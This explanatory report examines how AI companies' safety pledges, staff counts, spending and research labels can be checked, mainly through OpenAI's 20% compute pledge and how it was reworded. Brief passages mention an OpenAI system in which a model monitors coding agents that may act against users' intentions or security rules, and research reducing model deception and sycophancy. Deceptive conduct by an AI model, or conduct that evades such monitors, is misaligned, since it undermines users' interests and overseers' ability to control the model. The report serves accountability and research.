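If the pledged compute was to be spread evenly, the shortfall was much smaller than comparing "20%" with "1% to 2%" suggests. If most of it was to come in the fourth year, nobody could have shown a shortfall by May 2024. But OpenAI disbanded the team that month, so the team could not receive any compute later.

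### How OpenAI reworded the pledge

Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was dissolving the team and reassigning them. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), the company said it was redistributing the team's work. Such a redistribution can be genuine, but it removes the only group whose chip allocation outsiders had heard about. People were also leaving at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person) remained by August.

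On 22 July 2024, five members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honor its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating. Their wording left out which compute the 20 percent was a share of, the period it covered and the specific research it was for, although a footnote cited the original announcement. Because they asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, OpenAI could answer yes without giving one.

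At the end of the month, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" to AI safety. He wrote that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. NDTV's report of the reply described the promise as 20% of the company's computing resources, again leaving out the qualifier "we had secured". A day later Altman posted his own version, which Engadget reproduced in *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

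| Version | Share | Base | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured to date | Four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | At least 20% | Resources OpenAI "had secured" | "Multi-year" | AI safety across the company |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | None | Safety efforts across the company |

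Kwon kept the fixed base but dropped the end date and widened the purpose. Altman dropped the base as well, which makes the promise sound larger than it was. By writing "as we said last july", he also presented the new wording as the original. News outlets then changed it further. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* describes the company as allocating "up to 20%", which turns a minimum into a maximum, and in 2026 The Next Web described the pledge as 20% "of the company's compute".

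Zach Stein-Perlman, who also wrote the LessWrong post about the IAPS study, called OpenAI's reply to the senators "straightforward gaslighting". As far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had thought the compute was for the Superalignment team. He also thought OpenAI was partly to blame for the confusion over the base, because it could see that most people had misunderstood and did not correct them.

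He then corrected himself, writing that OpenAI had promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, not to the team. He still thought the pledge excluded the ordinary training that makes a finished model behave well, and the near-term work of OpenAI's other safety teams. He believed OpenAI had broken the spirit of the pledge by refusing the team both chips and a schedule for receiving them, even if the wording required no compute for safety until 2027.

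The corrected version fits the original text best. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so it can fairly say that it never reserved the compute for one team. But the same announcement described the new work as additional to safety efforts across the company, so OpenAI can't fairly say that the pledge always covered those efforts.

The wider purpose also makes the pledge far easier to meet. Suppose everything OpenAI calls safety, including tests before release and training models to refuse dangerous requests, takes 1% of its compute. With compute tripling every year, that adds up to 0.4*C* by July 2027, twice what the pledge requires on its smallest reading. OpenAI may therefore be truthful in saying it upholds the commitment as reworded, even if it has never given alignment research any extra compute. Much of that testing and training is dual-purpose work that any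 company selling a chatbot would have to do.

### What remains open until July 2027

As of December 2026, the pledge's four-year period has seven months left, so nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken the pledge as written. There is good evidence that it shortchanged the Superalignment team. But the people who spoke to Kahn and the New Yorker mostly knew about their own team, so their accounts don't establish whether other teams have since used enough compute on superintelligence alignment. Only OpenAI's internal records could settle that, if they show the size of the 2023 base and the chip time used for alignment research each quarter, broken down by chip type.

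The verdict in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is no evidence either way about chips, because the case depended on whether OpenAI had promised to remain a nonprofit, a promise OpenAI denied making. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* covered the end of the trial in 2026.

A more recent change, the integration of safety work into model development, may make the records harder to read. In 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left amid a reorganisation, and The Next Web quotes a note to employees about the importance of having safety work "integrated with frontier-model development". When the same training run serves both a product and its safety, someone has to decide how much of the run to count as safety, and a generous count could fulfil the whole pledge. Integration could well be good for safety, though, since researchers who join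 a project early can influence decisions that would be hard to reverse later.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

Applying the same six steps to the OpenAI Foundation's commitments reveals most of the same problems, although pledges of money seem easier to check because a dollar is a better-defined unit than a share of "secured" compute. The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial business, and it took its present name in a restructuring in October 2025.

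On its website, the OpenAI Foundation describes "an initial $25 billion commitment across two programs", one for life sciences and curing diseases and the other for "AI resilience". It defines AI resilience as practical technical solutions for "maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks". Only the second half of that definition is about safety. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, compared AI resilience to the cybersecurity that grew up around the internet to protect power grids, hospitals and banks, according to remarks quoted in Digital Health Insights. That could include core safety work, but also a good deal of ordinary security.

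Digital Watch's *OpenAI Foundation to fund global health and AI safety projects* replaced "AI resilience" with "AI safety" in its headline. Someone who read only the headline might enter the full $25 billion in a table of safety funding, but the commitment doesn't specify how the money is divided between health and AI resilience. AI resilience would get $2.5 billion if health got nine-tenths of the money, or $22.5 billion if health got a tenth.

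The foundation also gave no time frame for its commitment, as Newsday noted, so it has no deadline to miss. At $1 billion a year, the money would take 25 years to spend.

For a pledge, the equivalent of the base is the wealth behind it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. The $25 billion is about 15% of that, so the foundation looks able to afford it. However, it can't pay grantees with a valuation, and how much it can give will depend on how well a single company does.

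In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added a nearer target, saying it "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the following year in life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programs. "Expects" is weaker than a promise. The $1 billion includes early spending towards the $25 billion, so adding the two to get $26 billion would count some of the money twice. Fortune (2026) described its purposes as life science and health research, and softening the effects of AI on jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. Protecting children from harmful chatbots would not qualify as core safety work under the definition used here, though some readers would count it as AI safety.

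### What the foundation has paid

In 2025 the foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, nearly all of it seemingly through one scheme. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that in December 2025 the foundation awarded $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community organisations across the United States. The grants were meant to strengthen local communities and widen access to AI's opportunities. Little or none of the money paid for core safety work, though it may have been well spent.

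The OpenAI Foundation's giving rose steeply in 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), reported on 4 December that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. If that is right, the foundation has met its target early for approvals but has not yet met it for payments. An approved grant is firmer than a pledge because a recipient expects the money, but it does not count as spending until it is paid.

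The source of these figures is uncertain. 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* attributes them to the foundation's new tax filing. That filing covers 2025, so it can't be the source of figures for grants the foundation approved in 2026. The foundation most likely reported the numbers itself.

Some of the recipients are known. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), dated 1 October, lists 163 nonprofits that share $50 million for community services, arts and local journalism. Earlier that year, the foundation had announced $9.5 million to complete the first round of the same fund. Also in October, The Rockefeller Foundation's *Rockefeller Foundation, OpenAI Foundation Announce $50 Million Partnership* set out a joint scheme to help cities use AI in public services. Together these come to at most about $110 million, or 11% of the billion, and none of it is for core safety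 work.

That leaves at least $890 million in approvals. The reported total isn't broken down by program, so it doesn't show how much of the rest was for AI resilience, or how much of the AI resilience money was for core safety work. Counting the whole billion as safety funding is certainly wrong, and counting none of it is probably wrong too, because some grants for "minimizing its risks" may well pay for research that a strict definition would include. For now, the accurate entry is $1 billion approved, several hundred million paid, and an unknown share for safety.

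Adding up announcements can also inflate the total for the community grants. The foundation launched the People-First AI Fund in 2025 with $50 million, then announced awards from that money in two parts, $40.5 million and $9.5 million. In 2026 it committed another $50 million and later announced the 163 organisations that would receive it. Someone who added up all five announcements would get $200 million for a fund that has given away $100 million. The second $50 million is also part of the $1 billion, so listing both would count it twice. Misprints can cause much larger errors. Digital Health Insights reported the original fund as $50 billion, which is a thousand times too much and twice the foundation's entire commitment.

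### A billion dollars of access

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company, separately pledged $1 billion for cyberdefense. This pledge is easy to confuse with the foundation's billion, and The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) and The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) both mention "AI safety" in their headlines. The News International describes the pledge as subsidized access to OpenAI's own security tools. According to The Straits Times, it also covers training and technical help, with priority for operators of essential services in the United States.

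OpenAI sets the price of its tools, so it has a lot of control over how much a given amount of access is worth. Suppose a water company gets $100,000 of access at list price, and serving it costs OpenAI $20,000 in chips and staff if the company uses all of it. The company might have paid $100,000 for that access, or might never have bought it. If it uses only a tenth of its allowance, OpenAI may spend closer to $2,000. A table of spending should use the cost of the access customers used, which an outsider can't work out from the announced $1 billion.

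Whether the pledge counts as AI safety depends on the definition. Helping hospitals and power companies withstand attacks by AI systems reduces serious harm from advanced AI. But it also introduces those organisations to products that OpenAI sells, so it is dual-purpose work at best. OpenAI might have given some of the same customers discounts anyway, as ordinary marketing.

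## Check a company's reported safety staff and spending

An outsider can compare a pledge with the company's original wording. Companies rarely publish staff figures precise enough to check that way, so the simplest approach is to ask companies for them. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades leading AI companies on safety, has done so in three surveys since mid-2025, but most of the answers contain no number.

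### What companies answer when asked

The survey asks each company to list any teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research", such as dangerous-capability tests or interpretability. For each team, the company should give a name, a mission, and the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers. The company should also distinguish immediate product safety from forward-looking research, and count each person once, under their primary team.

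The question is good because it specifies the unit and rules out double counting. The wording is nearly the same in the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, so the answers should be comparable.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Multiple teams", no number | Seven subteams and projects, no number | Eight subteams and projects, no number |
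| Anthropic | No survey response | Names of teams, no number | Names of teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No survey response | Blank | Blank |
| Meta | No survey response | No survey response | Names of teams, no number |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Confidential | "20~30" in three teams | "10+" in one team |
| xAI | Four people in two teams | Blank | No survey response |

The numbers add up to 4 safety staff in summer 2025, 20 to 30 that winter, and at least 10 in summer 2026. Readers can learn almost nothing about the industry from these totals, because they depend on which company happened to answer.

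In 2026 OpenAI named two leaders, Johannes Heidecke for safety systems and Mia Glaese for alignment, and listed eight "subteams and projects" under them. Because the list combines subteams and projects, it doesn't show how many teams there are. Of the eight, only Preparedness, which deals with catastrophic risks, was missing from the winter list. OpenAI had announced its Preparedness team in 2023, so the difference between the lists doesn't mean that the team was new.

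Anthropic referred to its "origin as a safety research lab" and named teams for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm) "and more". Meta named an AI security team and a "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team", which could be one team or three.

Google DeepMind left the question blank twice, although it answered others in the same surveys. The blanks could be refusals or oversights, so they aren't evidence that it lacks safety teams. The published 2026 table also has a mistake in the preceding question, where the answer listed under OpenAI discusses "3.1 Pro" and the "FSF", a Google model and Google's safety framework. The answer about teams does seem to be OpenAI's own, because it names OpenAI's managers and closely matches the winter version.

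Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave three different answers about its safety staff. It first called the matter confidential, then reported 20 to 30 people across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams without describing their missions. Every developer has to do post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, so the figure probably included many people who weren't doing safety research. In summer 2026 the company reported "10+" people in a Safety Center that works on immediate product safety. The figure probably fell because Z.ai listed fewer teams, but on a graph it could look as if the company had halved its safety staff within about half a year.

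xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the only American company in these surveys to give numbers. In summer 2025 it reported three people under the heading "AI Safety Engineer" and one in product safety. The three did both fundamental research and product improvements such as safety classifiers, which are programs that detect harmful requests or answers. A count of forward-looking research alone would therefore give somewhere between 0 and 3 FTE.

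A year later, the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. The four people may have left, or the reviewers may not have considered four people a meaningful team. xAI hadn't answered that year's survey, so outsiders couldn't tell which.

Many companies don't answer the Future of Life Institute's safety survey. *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists responses from three of seven companies that summer and five of eight in the winter. In 2026, five of the nine companies the institute graded responded; Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. A company with a small safety team has little to gain from giving an exact number when its rivals can just write "multiple teams".

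### Figures companies publish themselves

Companies sometimes volunteer staff figures, usually in a form that suits them. In August 2024, Rohin Shah and two colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that their team had grown by 39% in the previous year and by 37% so far that year. Together, these increases multiply the team's size by 1.9, which could mean growth from 20 people to 38 or from 50 to 95. Readers can't work out the team's size from the percentages alone. The percentages also don't separate new hires from people who transferred from elsewhere in Google, and the question of whether someone's work changed applies only to the transfers.

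In May 2023 Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that nearly 350 people there worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time, and that it was a core part of the job for the rest. If the other 220 or so spent between a fifth and a half of their time on it, the total was the equivalent of about 173 to 239 full-time employees.

A year later, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* put the total at about 400, with more than half working on responsible AI full-time. The total had grown by about a seventh, and the number of full-time staff by more than half. Assuming Microsoft kept the same definition, the total alone understated the growth in dedicated staff. But "responsible AI" includes fairness, privacy and accessibility, so only some of these people do core safety work.

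Meta's number is by far the largest. In September 2021, the company, then called Facebook, said it had 40,000 people working on "safety and security". Most of that work is content moderation, fraud prevention and account protection. Even an analyst interested in AI's present harms should leave out most of these people, because they deal mainly with what users post, not with what AI systems do. Meta did not present them as AI safety staff, but readers could easily mistake them for AI safety staff if a table listed them under "safety staff".

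Someone could list Anthropic's entire workforce in such a table, because the company says it began as a safety research lab. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that it had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. The next table shows the effect of adding each of these figures to the 2025 count of about 1,100 FTE worldwide. For Anthropic, it first removes the 40 FTE already in that count, but it ignores any other overlap.

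| Figure | Who is in it | New world total |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 40,000 | Mostly moderators and security staff | 41,100 |
| Anthropic, 5,300 | All employees | 6,360 |
| Microsoft, 400 | Responsible AI staff, many part-time | 1,500 |
| Z.ai, 30 | Evaluation, safety and post-training staff | 1,130 |
| xAI, 4 | Safety researchers and product staff | 1,104 |

One bad entry from a large company can therefore distort the total far more than many small errors. An analyst with little time should start with the largest figure and ask what the people included in it did last week.

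### What reorganisation does to a count

A company can dissolve a safety team without ending its work, or keep a team's name after most of its people have left. OpenAI has reorganised often enough that both possibilities are worth checking. Besides the Superalignment team, it broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. Miles Brundage, who led that work, announced the change when he left in October 2024. He wrote that the team's economic researchers would move under the chief economist and the others would join various teams.

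In February 2026 OpenAI also dissolved its Mission Alignment team and reassigned its six or seven members. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had already advised the company in summer 2025 to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". They were probably right that OpenAI had lost people, but the closure of a team doesn't show how much of its work stopped.

Suppose a safety team of 12 dissolves. Four people leave the company, three start building products, and five continue the same research in another department. An outsider who relies on team pages will record a loss of 12 FTE, but the actual loss is 7, which is still serious.

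Suppose another company merges its 12 alignment researchers and the 30 people who enforce its usage rules into a department called Safety Systems. The department has 42 people, but nobody's work has changed. If the company then moves 10 of the enforcement staff to dangerous-capability tests, 22 people will be doing core safety work. An analyst who counts only the original 12 researchers will miss those 10, and one who counts the whole department will include 20 people too many.

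An analyst can settle such cases by tracking people instead of teams, looking for a current job title and recent work for each person on the old team page. This is practical for a team of 12. For a department of 200, a random sample of 30 or 40 people would give a rough answer. Lists of managers go out of date even faster. For example, Heidecke, whom OpenAI named as a safety leader in the 2026 survey, left later that year.

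### Evidence from outside the company

Team pages are the usual starting point. Anthropic's survey answer, for instance, linked to the websites of several of its research teams. Such pages list names and topics, but companies update them irregularly and may leave out people who prefer not to appear. LinkedIn can instead lead to counting too many people, because users choose their own job titles and some forget to change them after leaving.

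Authorship is harder to inflate, since a paper shows that somebody did the work, but it doesn't show how much time each author spent. A safety paper may have 30 authors, including an intern, two professors and an engineer who spent a week fixing the code. Authorship counts also miss people whose work is never made public, which is common in security and in tests of unreleased models.

Two incomplete lists can give a better estimate of a safety team's size than either one alone. Suppose 40 current employees wrote safety papers in the past year, 30 call themselves safety researchers on LinkedIn, and 20 are on both lists. Together the lists contain 50 people, but some staff will be on neither. Two-thirds of the LinkedIn group wrote papers (20 of 30). If the same share of the whole team did, the 40 people who wrote papers belong to a team of 60.

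Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. If *a* people are on one list, *b* are on the other and *m* are on both, the estimate is *ab*/*m*. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. That is unlikely to be quite true here. People who publish are probably also more likely to keep public profiles, which would make the estimate of 60 too low. Outside co-authors and occasional contributors push the estimate up, so the analyst has to remove them first.

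Job adverts show what a company means by a title. If an advert for a "safety engineer" mostly describes keeping a service online, the company's other safety engineers may do similar work. But an advert doesn't show how many people the company hired, because one advert may lead to five hires or none.

Former staff can say what the people in a team really did, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he estimated how many safety researchers had left OpenAI. But they usually know their own team best, and some leave angry, which can bias their accounts. A lack of complaints that a team was mostly for show is also weak evidence, because former staff may not be able to complain safely. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta in 2026 for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company.

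An analyst should look up a team's earlier names in archived web pages and old papers. If the same people published under a different team name two years ago, the company may have just relabeled them as safety staff. Comparing their recent papers with their older ones should show whether their work has changed. Companies also change their names, and an analyst who didn't know that Zhipu AI had become Z.ai could count the same staff twice.

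### Safety work outside safety teams

All these checks tend to miss people who work on safety outside a safety team. The survey's wording covers only teams whose main focus is technical safety research, so the answers also leave out part-time contributors in product teams and anyone who works on policy or governance.

That could be a large omission. For example, a company might have 5,300 employees, 200 of whom work full-time on safety teams. If one in ten of the other 5,100 spends a day a week on core safety work, that adds 102 FTE, and the outside count of 200 would miss about a third of the true total. All of these numbers except the 5,300 are invented, but they are plausible.

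In its 2026 survey answers, OpenAI described a system in which one of its most capable models reviews the actions of its internal coding agents (AI systems that write and run software). The system alerts staff when an agent may be acting against a user's intentions or the company's security rules. Building and maintaining such a system is core safety work under the definition used here, but a count of safety researchers will leave out any infrastructure engineers who do it.

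Enforcing usage rules is more often dual-purpose work. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. If the share was the same in the first half of the year, those customers brought in roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion in that period. Finding them takes staff, and a company that drops them loses income. This suggests that some enforcement goes beyond what the product needs, though a company would also remove fraudsters and spammers for purely commercial reasons.

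The best-known outside count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, included Google DeepMind in its non-technical list but left out Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which also had people working on safety or governance. After a reader pointed this out, the analyst agreed to add more of the leading companies.

Taken literally, the argument that safety is built into all of a company's work would give every employee a discount weight of 1, and outsiders can't check it. A company that wants credit for part-time work could instead list the tasks, the number of people on each and the share of their time. If it reported that sixty product engineers spent about a fifth of their time on misuse tests between January and June, that would add 12 FTE for that half-year, and former staff could say whether the claim was true. Until a company gives that much detail, it seems fairer to estimate a range for the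 missing work than to enter zero, which would look precise but almost certainly be wrong. In the invented company, an analyst who thought that between one in twenty and one in five of the other staff gave a day a week to safety would add 51 to 204 FTE, which is a wide range.

### When AI agents do safety research

Headcount also becomes a less informative measure of safety work as AI systems take over some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. OpenAI listed "Automating Alignment" among its subteams and projects in both surveys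 where it named them.

A team of ten with many agents may now get more done on such problems than a team of thirty without them. That doesn't make the ten people equal to thirty full-time equivalents, because the agents did well on failures that researchers had already described and could measure. People still have to decide which problems matter and whether a result means what it seems to.

Counting agents as staff would be worse, because a company can run one copy of a model for a day or a thousand copies for a few minutes, and so could announce almost any number of "AI safety researchers". A better record would give the number of people and, separately, the computing power they and their agents used. This would also make it harder for a company to cite a large safety staff that has few chips to work with.

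### Safety costs in prospectuses and tax returns

Spending figures would cover both staff and computing power. Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish detailed accounts, but American accounting rules require them to disclose only their total research and development costs and don't require a separate figure for safety. The same line can therefore include both an interpretability project and the training of a new commercial model. An analyst who counted the whole line as safety spending would be relabeling the company's other research as safety work.

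The cover of Anthropic's share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed in October 2026, presents the company's legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. That duty may influence managers' decisions, but it doesn't set a safety budget or a number of safety staff.

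The accounts do help show how large a safety budget would be relative to the company's total costs. Nolan reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, which implies operating costs of about $17 billion, so 1% of costs is about $170 million. As an invented example, if Anthropic had 200 full-time safety researchers who each cost $1 million a year, they would cost $100 million over the six months, or 0.6% of the total. The chips they used could easily cost more than that.

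Adding a company's net loss to its revenue can overstate its spending. Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of convertible notes (debts that can turn into shares). Adding the full loss to revenue gives $97 billion, which would make safety's share of spending look nearly six times too small.

An estimate of safety pay that counts only salaries could be far below one that includes shares given to employees. Anthropic also published an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, which leaves out those shares and some charitable gifts. That is about $2.3 billion higher than its operating result, which was a loss.

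A prospectus may also have a different bias from a press release. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was playing down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Investors may see safety research as spending that won't earn a return. If he is right, a company might emphasise its safety work when recruiting researchers and say less about it when selling shares.

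Investors have a reason to care whether safety work is genuine. Anthropic warned them that many employees had joined for its safety mission, and that some might leave if they came to feel the company wasn't living up to it. Those employees can see much more of what safety teams do than an investor can, so an unexplained wave of resignations among them would be a reason to look again at a reported headcount, even if the number hadn't changed.

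"Safety" is also harder to define at SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. SpaceX launches rockets and runs factories, so a safety budget there could include launch safety and the prevention of workplace accidents. An analyst would have to separate the AI business's spending from the rest before calculating how much of it goes to AI safety.

Tax returns are another possible source for OpenAI, because American nonprofits must publish theirs. The standard form asks for the organisation's "mission or most significant activities". OpenAI's nonprofit gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity" in its return for 2023, and as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" in its return for 2024. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar, pointed out the omission of "safely" in *The Conversation* in February 2026.

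The change may reflect OpenAI's priorities, or what its lawyers preferred during a restructuring. It isn't evidence of a cut in safety staff or spending, and the earlier use of "safely" wasn't evidence of their size. The same form also lists what a nonprofit spent on its largest programmes, which would be more useful. But OpenAI's researchers work for its commercial business, and the nonprofit's return doesn't break down that business's payroll by type of research.

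## Check research and grants that carry the safety label

Academics have to apply for funding every few years, so funders' priorities strongly affect how academics describe their work. Suppose a professor who has spent ten years on robot controllers applies to a new programme for safe or trustworthy AI. She may only need to rewrite the title and first page of an existing proposal. If she wins, her grant, her students and their papers can all be counted in the totals for AI safety, even though her laboratory is doing the same work as before.

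Richard Ren and colleagues described this incentive in a 2024 paper with the same title as Scholl's post, *Safetywashing*. They wrote that researchers may frame their work as safety to appeal to grantmakers even when it mostly advances general capability, meaning a model's performance across knowledge and reasoning tasks. They also thought that work often counts as safety by default because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it. Both claims are plausible, but the paper gives no examples of relabeled grants and no estimate of their number. The evidence that grant applicants relabel their work is anecdotal, so an analyst who wants to discount a particular programme has to look at its projects.

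### What one American programme asked for

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation invited proposals for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a programme with a planned budget of $20 million, half for 2023 and half for 2024. American universities, colleges and non-profit research organisations could apply for grants of up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four. Each researcher could join only one proposal per deadline and hold at most two of the programme's awards.

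NSF's rules made relabeling harder. Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and plan how to test it. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked any of four required sections. NSF also excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly as a by-product of better accuracy on standard tasks, so a proposal for a better image classifier with the word "safe" added should have failed.

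The call otherwise defined safety broadly, including reliability under uncertainty and human error in fields such as medicine, criminal justice, finance and robotics. Many engineers had worked on such problems for years without calling them AI safety. But NSF excluded research on securing systems against attackers, which many AI safety researchers would include. It also required every proposal's title to begin with "SLES", the programme's initials, so the label on a project shows only which programme funded it.

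NSF announced a total of $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first round. Most concern robots, self-driving cars, power grids or reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error). One team at the University of Virginia, for example, planned to stress-test self-driving software with rare but realistic situations. Only two projects are clearly about generative AI, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois.

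A reader counting only core safety work might include those two and perhaps a third, a Wisconsin project on detecting data unlike anything a system saw in training. The announcement doesn't give amounts for individual projects, but at the average of about $1 million each, these would account for $2 million to $3 million of the $10.9 million. A safety engineer could reasonably count all eleven. NSF published its definition in advance, so there is no need to suspect it of padding the total.

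The programme can also lead to double counting. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that partnered with NSF on the programme, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers. The programme's $20 million probably includes that $5 million, so a survey of funders that adds the two amounts would report $25 million.

### Compare a project with earlier work

An analyst who wants to know whether a grant paid for anything new has to find out what the researchers were doing before. NSF's announcement lists universities and project titles but no researchers. NSF's public award database lists the researchers and their earlier NSF grants, along with each project's abstract, start date and amount.

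The later papers are fairly easy to find because NSF requires grantees to acknowledge the grant by number. Grantees must also write a public report on what the project achieved, which NSF posts exactly as submitted. The analyst can then compare the problem, method and tests in papers from the three years before the grant with those in the papers that acknowledge it. The introduction is the least useful part to compare because it is the easiest to rewrite.

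Suppose a professor published a dozen papers on controllers for delivery drones before winning $800,000. Eight later papers acknowledge the grant:

- Three present the same kind of controller with a new paragraph about safety.
- Three add a proven limit on how often a drone can stray into forbidden airspace.
- Two apply the method to AI agents that operate software.

The first three papers are relabeled and the other five are new work. But if an earlier robotics grant had already promised the work on forbidden airspace, only the two papers on agents are clearly additional. If each paper cost the same, between $200,000 and $500,000 of the $800,000 grant paid for additional work. Papers don't all cost the same, so this range is rough, but it is better than counting all of the grant or none of it.

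Similarity between a grant project and the researcher's earlier work is weak evidence of relabeling by itself. NSF asks reviewers how well qualified a team is to do what it proposes, so winners will usually have published on something close to their project. Some of that earlier research may also have met the programme's definition of AI safety. In that case, the researcher was already doing AI safety work before it had that label, and the old count was wrong to leave her out.

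Nobody appears to have made this comparison for the 11 projects, so they don't support either a high or a low estimate of relabeling. There are few enough that one person could compare them all in a few weeks.

### A count of papers at three conferences

Checking researchers one at a time isn't practical for a whole field. A tracker published in 2026 instead covers all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) have accepted since 2019. It doesn't yet include NeurIPS 2026.

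A language model used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: AI safety, meaning misalignment and risks from frontier systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety, then assigned each of those to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
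|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The analysts also searched the full text of about 2,300 of the safety papers for links to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. About 600 papers had a verifiable link, in either an author's affiliation or the acknowledgments. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funder in only 10. The share of papers with a link fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of the 954 they could retrieve in 2026, or about 16%. These figures are minimums because the analysts estimate that they missed around a tenth of affiliations.

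So most of the growth came from people with no visible connection to the older AI safety community. They may have taken up safety research or relabeled the research they were already doing.

### New research or a new label

The tracker classifies papers by title and abstract, which leaves room for relabeling because authors put their labels there. If someone added a sentence about misaligned AI to the abstract of an ordinary interpretability paper, the model might well change the paper's class. The three largest subfields are interpretability (657 papers), training models to behave as intended (457), and robustness to adversarial inputs (298). Together they make up about 60% of the total, and all three have uses that have little to do with catastrophe. Newer topics such as scheming (34 papers) and dangerous-capability tests (55) are harder to confuse with older research, but they make up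 a much smaller share.

There is also good evidence of real growth. The number of safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, which is about the earliest that research prompted by ChatGPT could have passed peer review. There was no popular chatbot in 2019, so hardly anyone could have studied how to stop one from giving dangerous instructions. The tracker also applied the same rubric to every year and had separate classes for fairness and reliability, so a paper about either shouldn't have been counted as safety just for using the word "trustworthy".

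Even if every paper without a link were relabeled work, the field would still have grown. Linked papers alone rose from 5 to 150, or from about 0.2% of accepted papers to 1.25%. That is nearly a sevenfold increase in share, though the base of five papers makes the multiple very uncertain. Papers without a link rose from 4 to about 800. Real growth probably explains most of that increase too, since so much of the subject matter is new, but the tracker wasn't designed to separate real growth from relabeling.

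Someone could separate them using the tracker's public data and prompts. One test would be to delete phrases such as "AI safety" from the abstracts of 100 unlinked papers from 2026 and run the classifier again. If 20 papers dropped out, roughly 160 of the 800 would be counted only because of their wording. Reading a few of the authors' earlier papers would then show whether the remaining 80 were new work.

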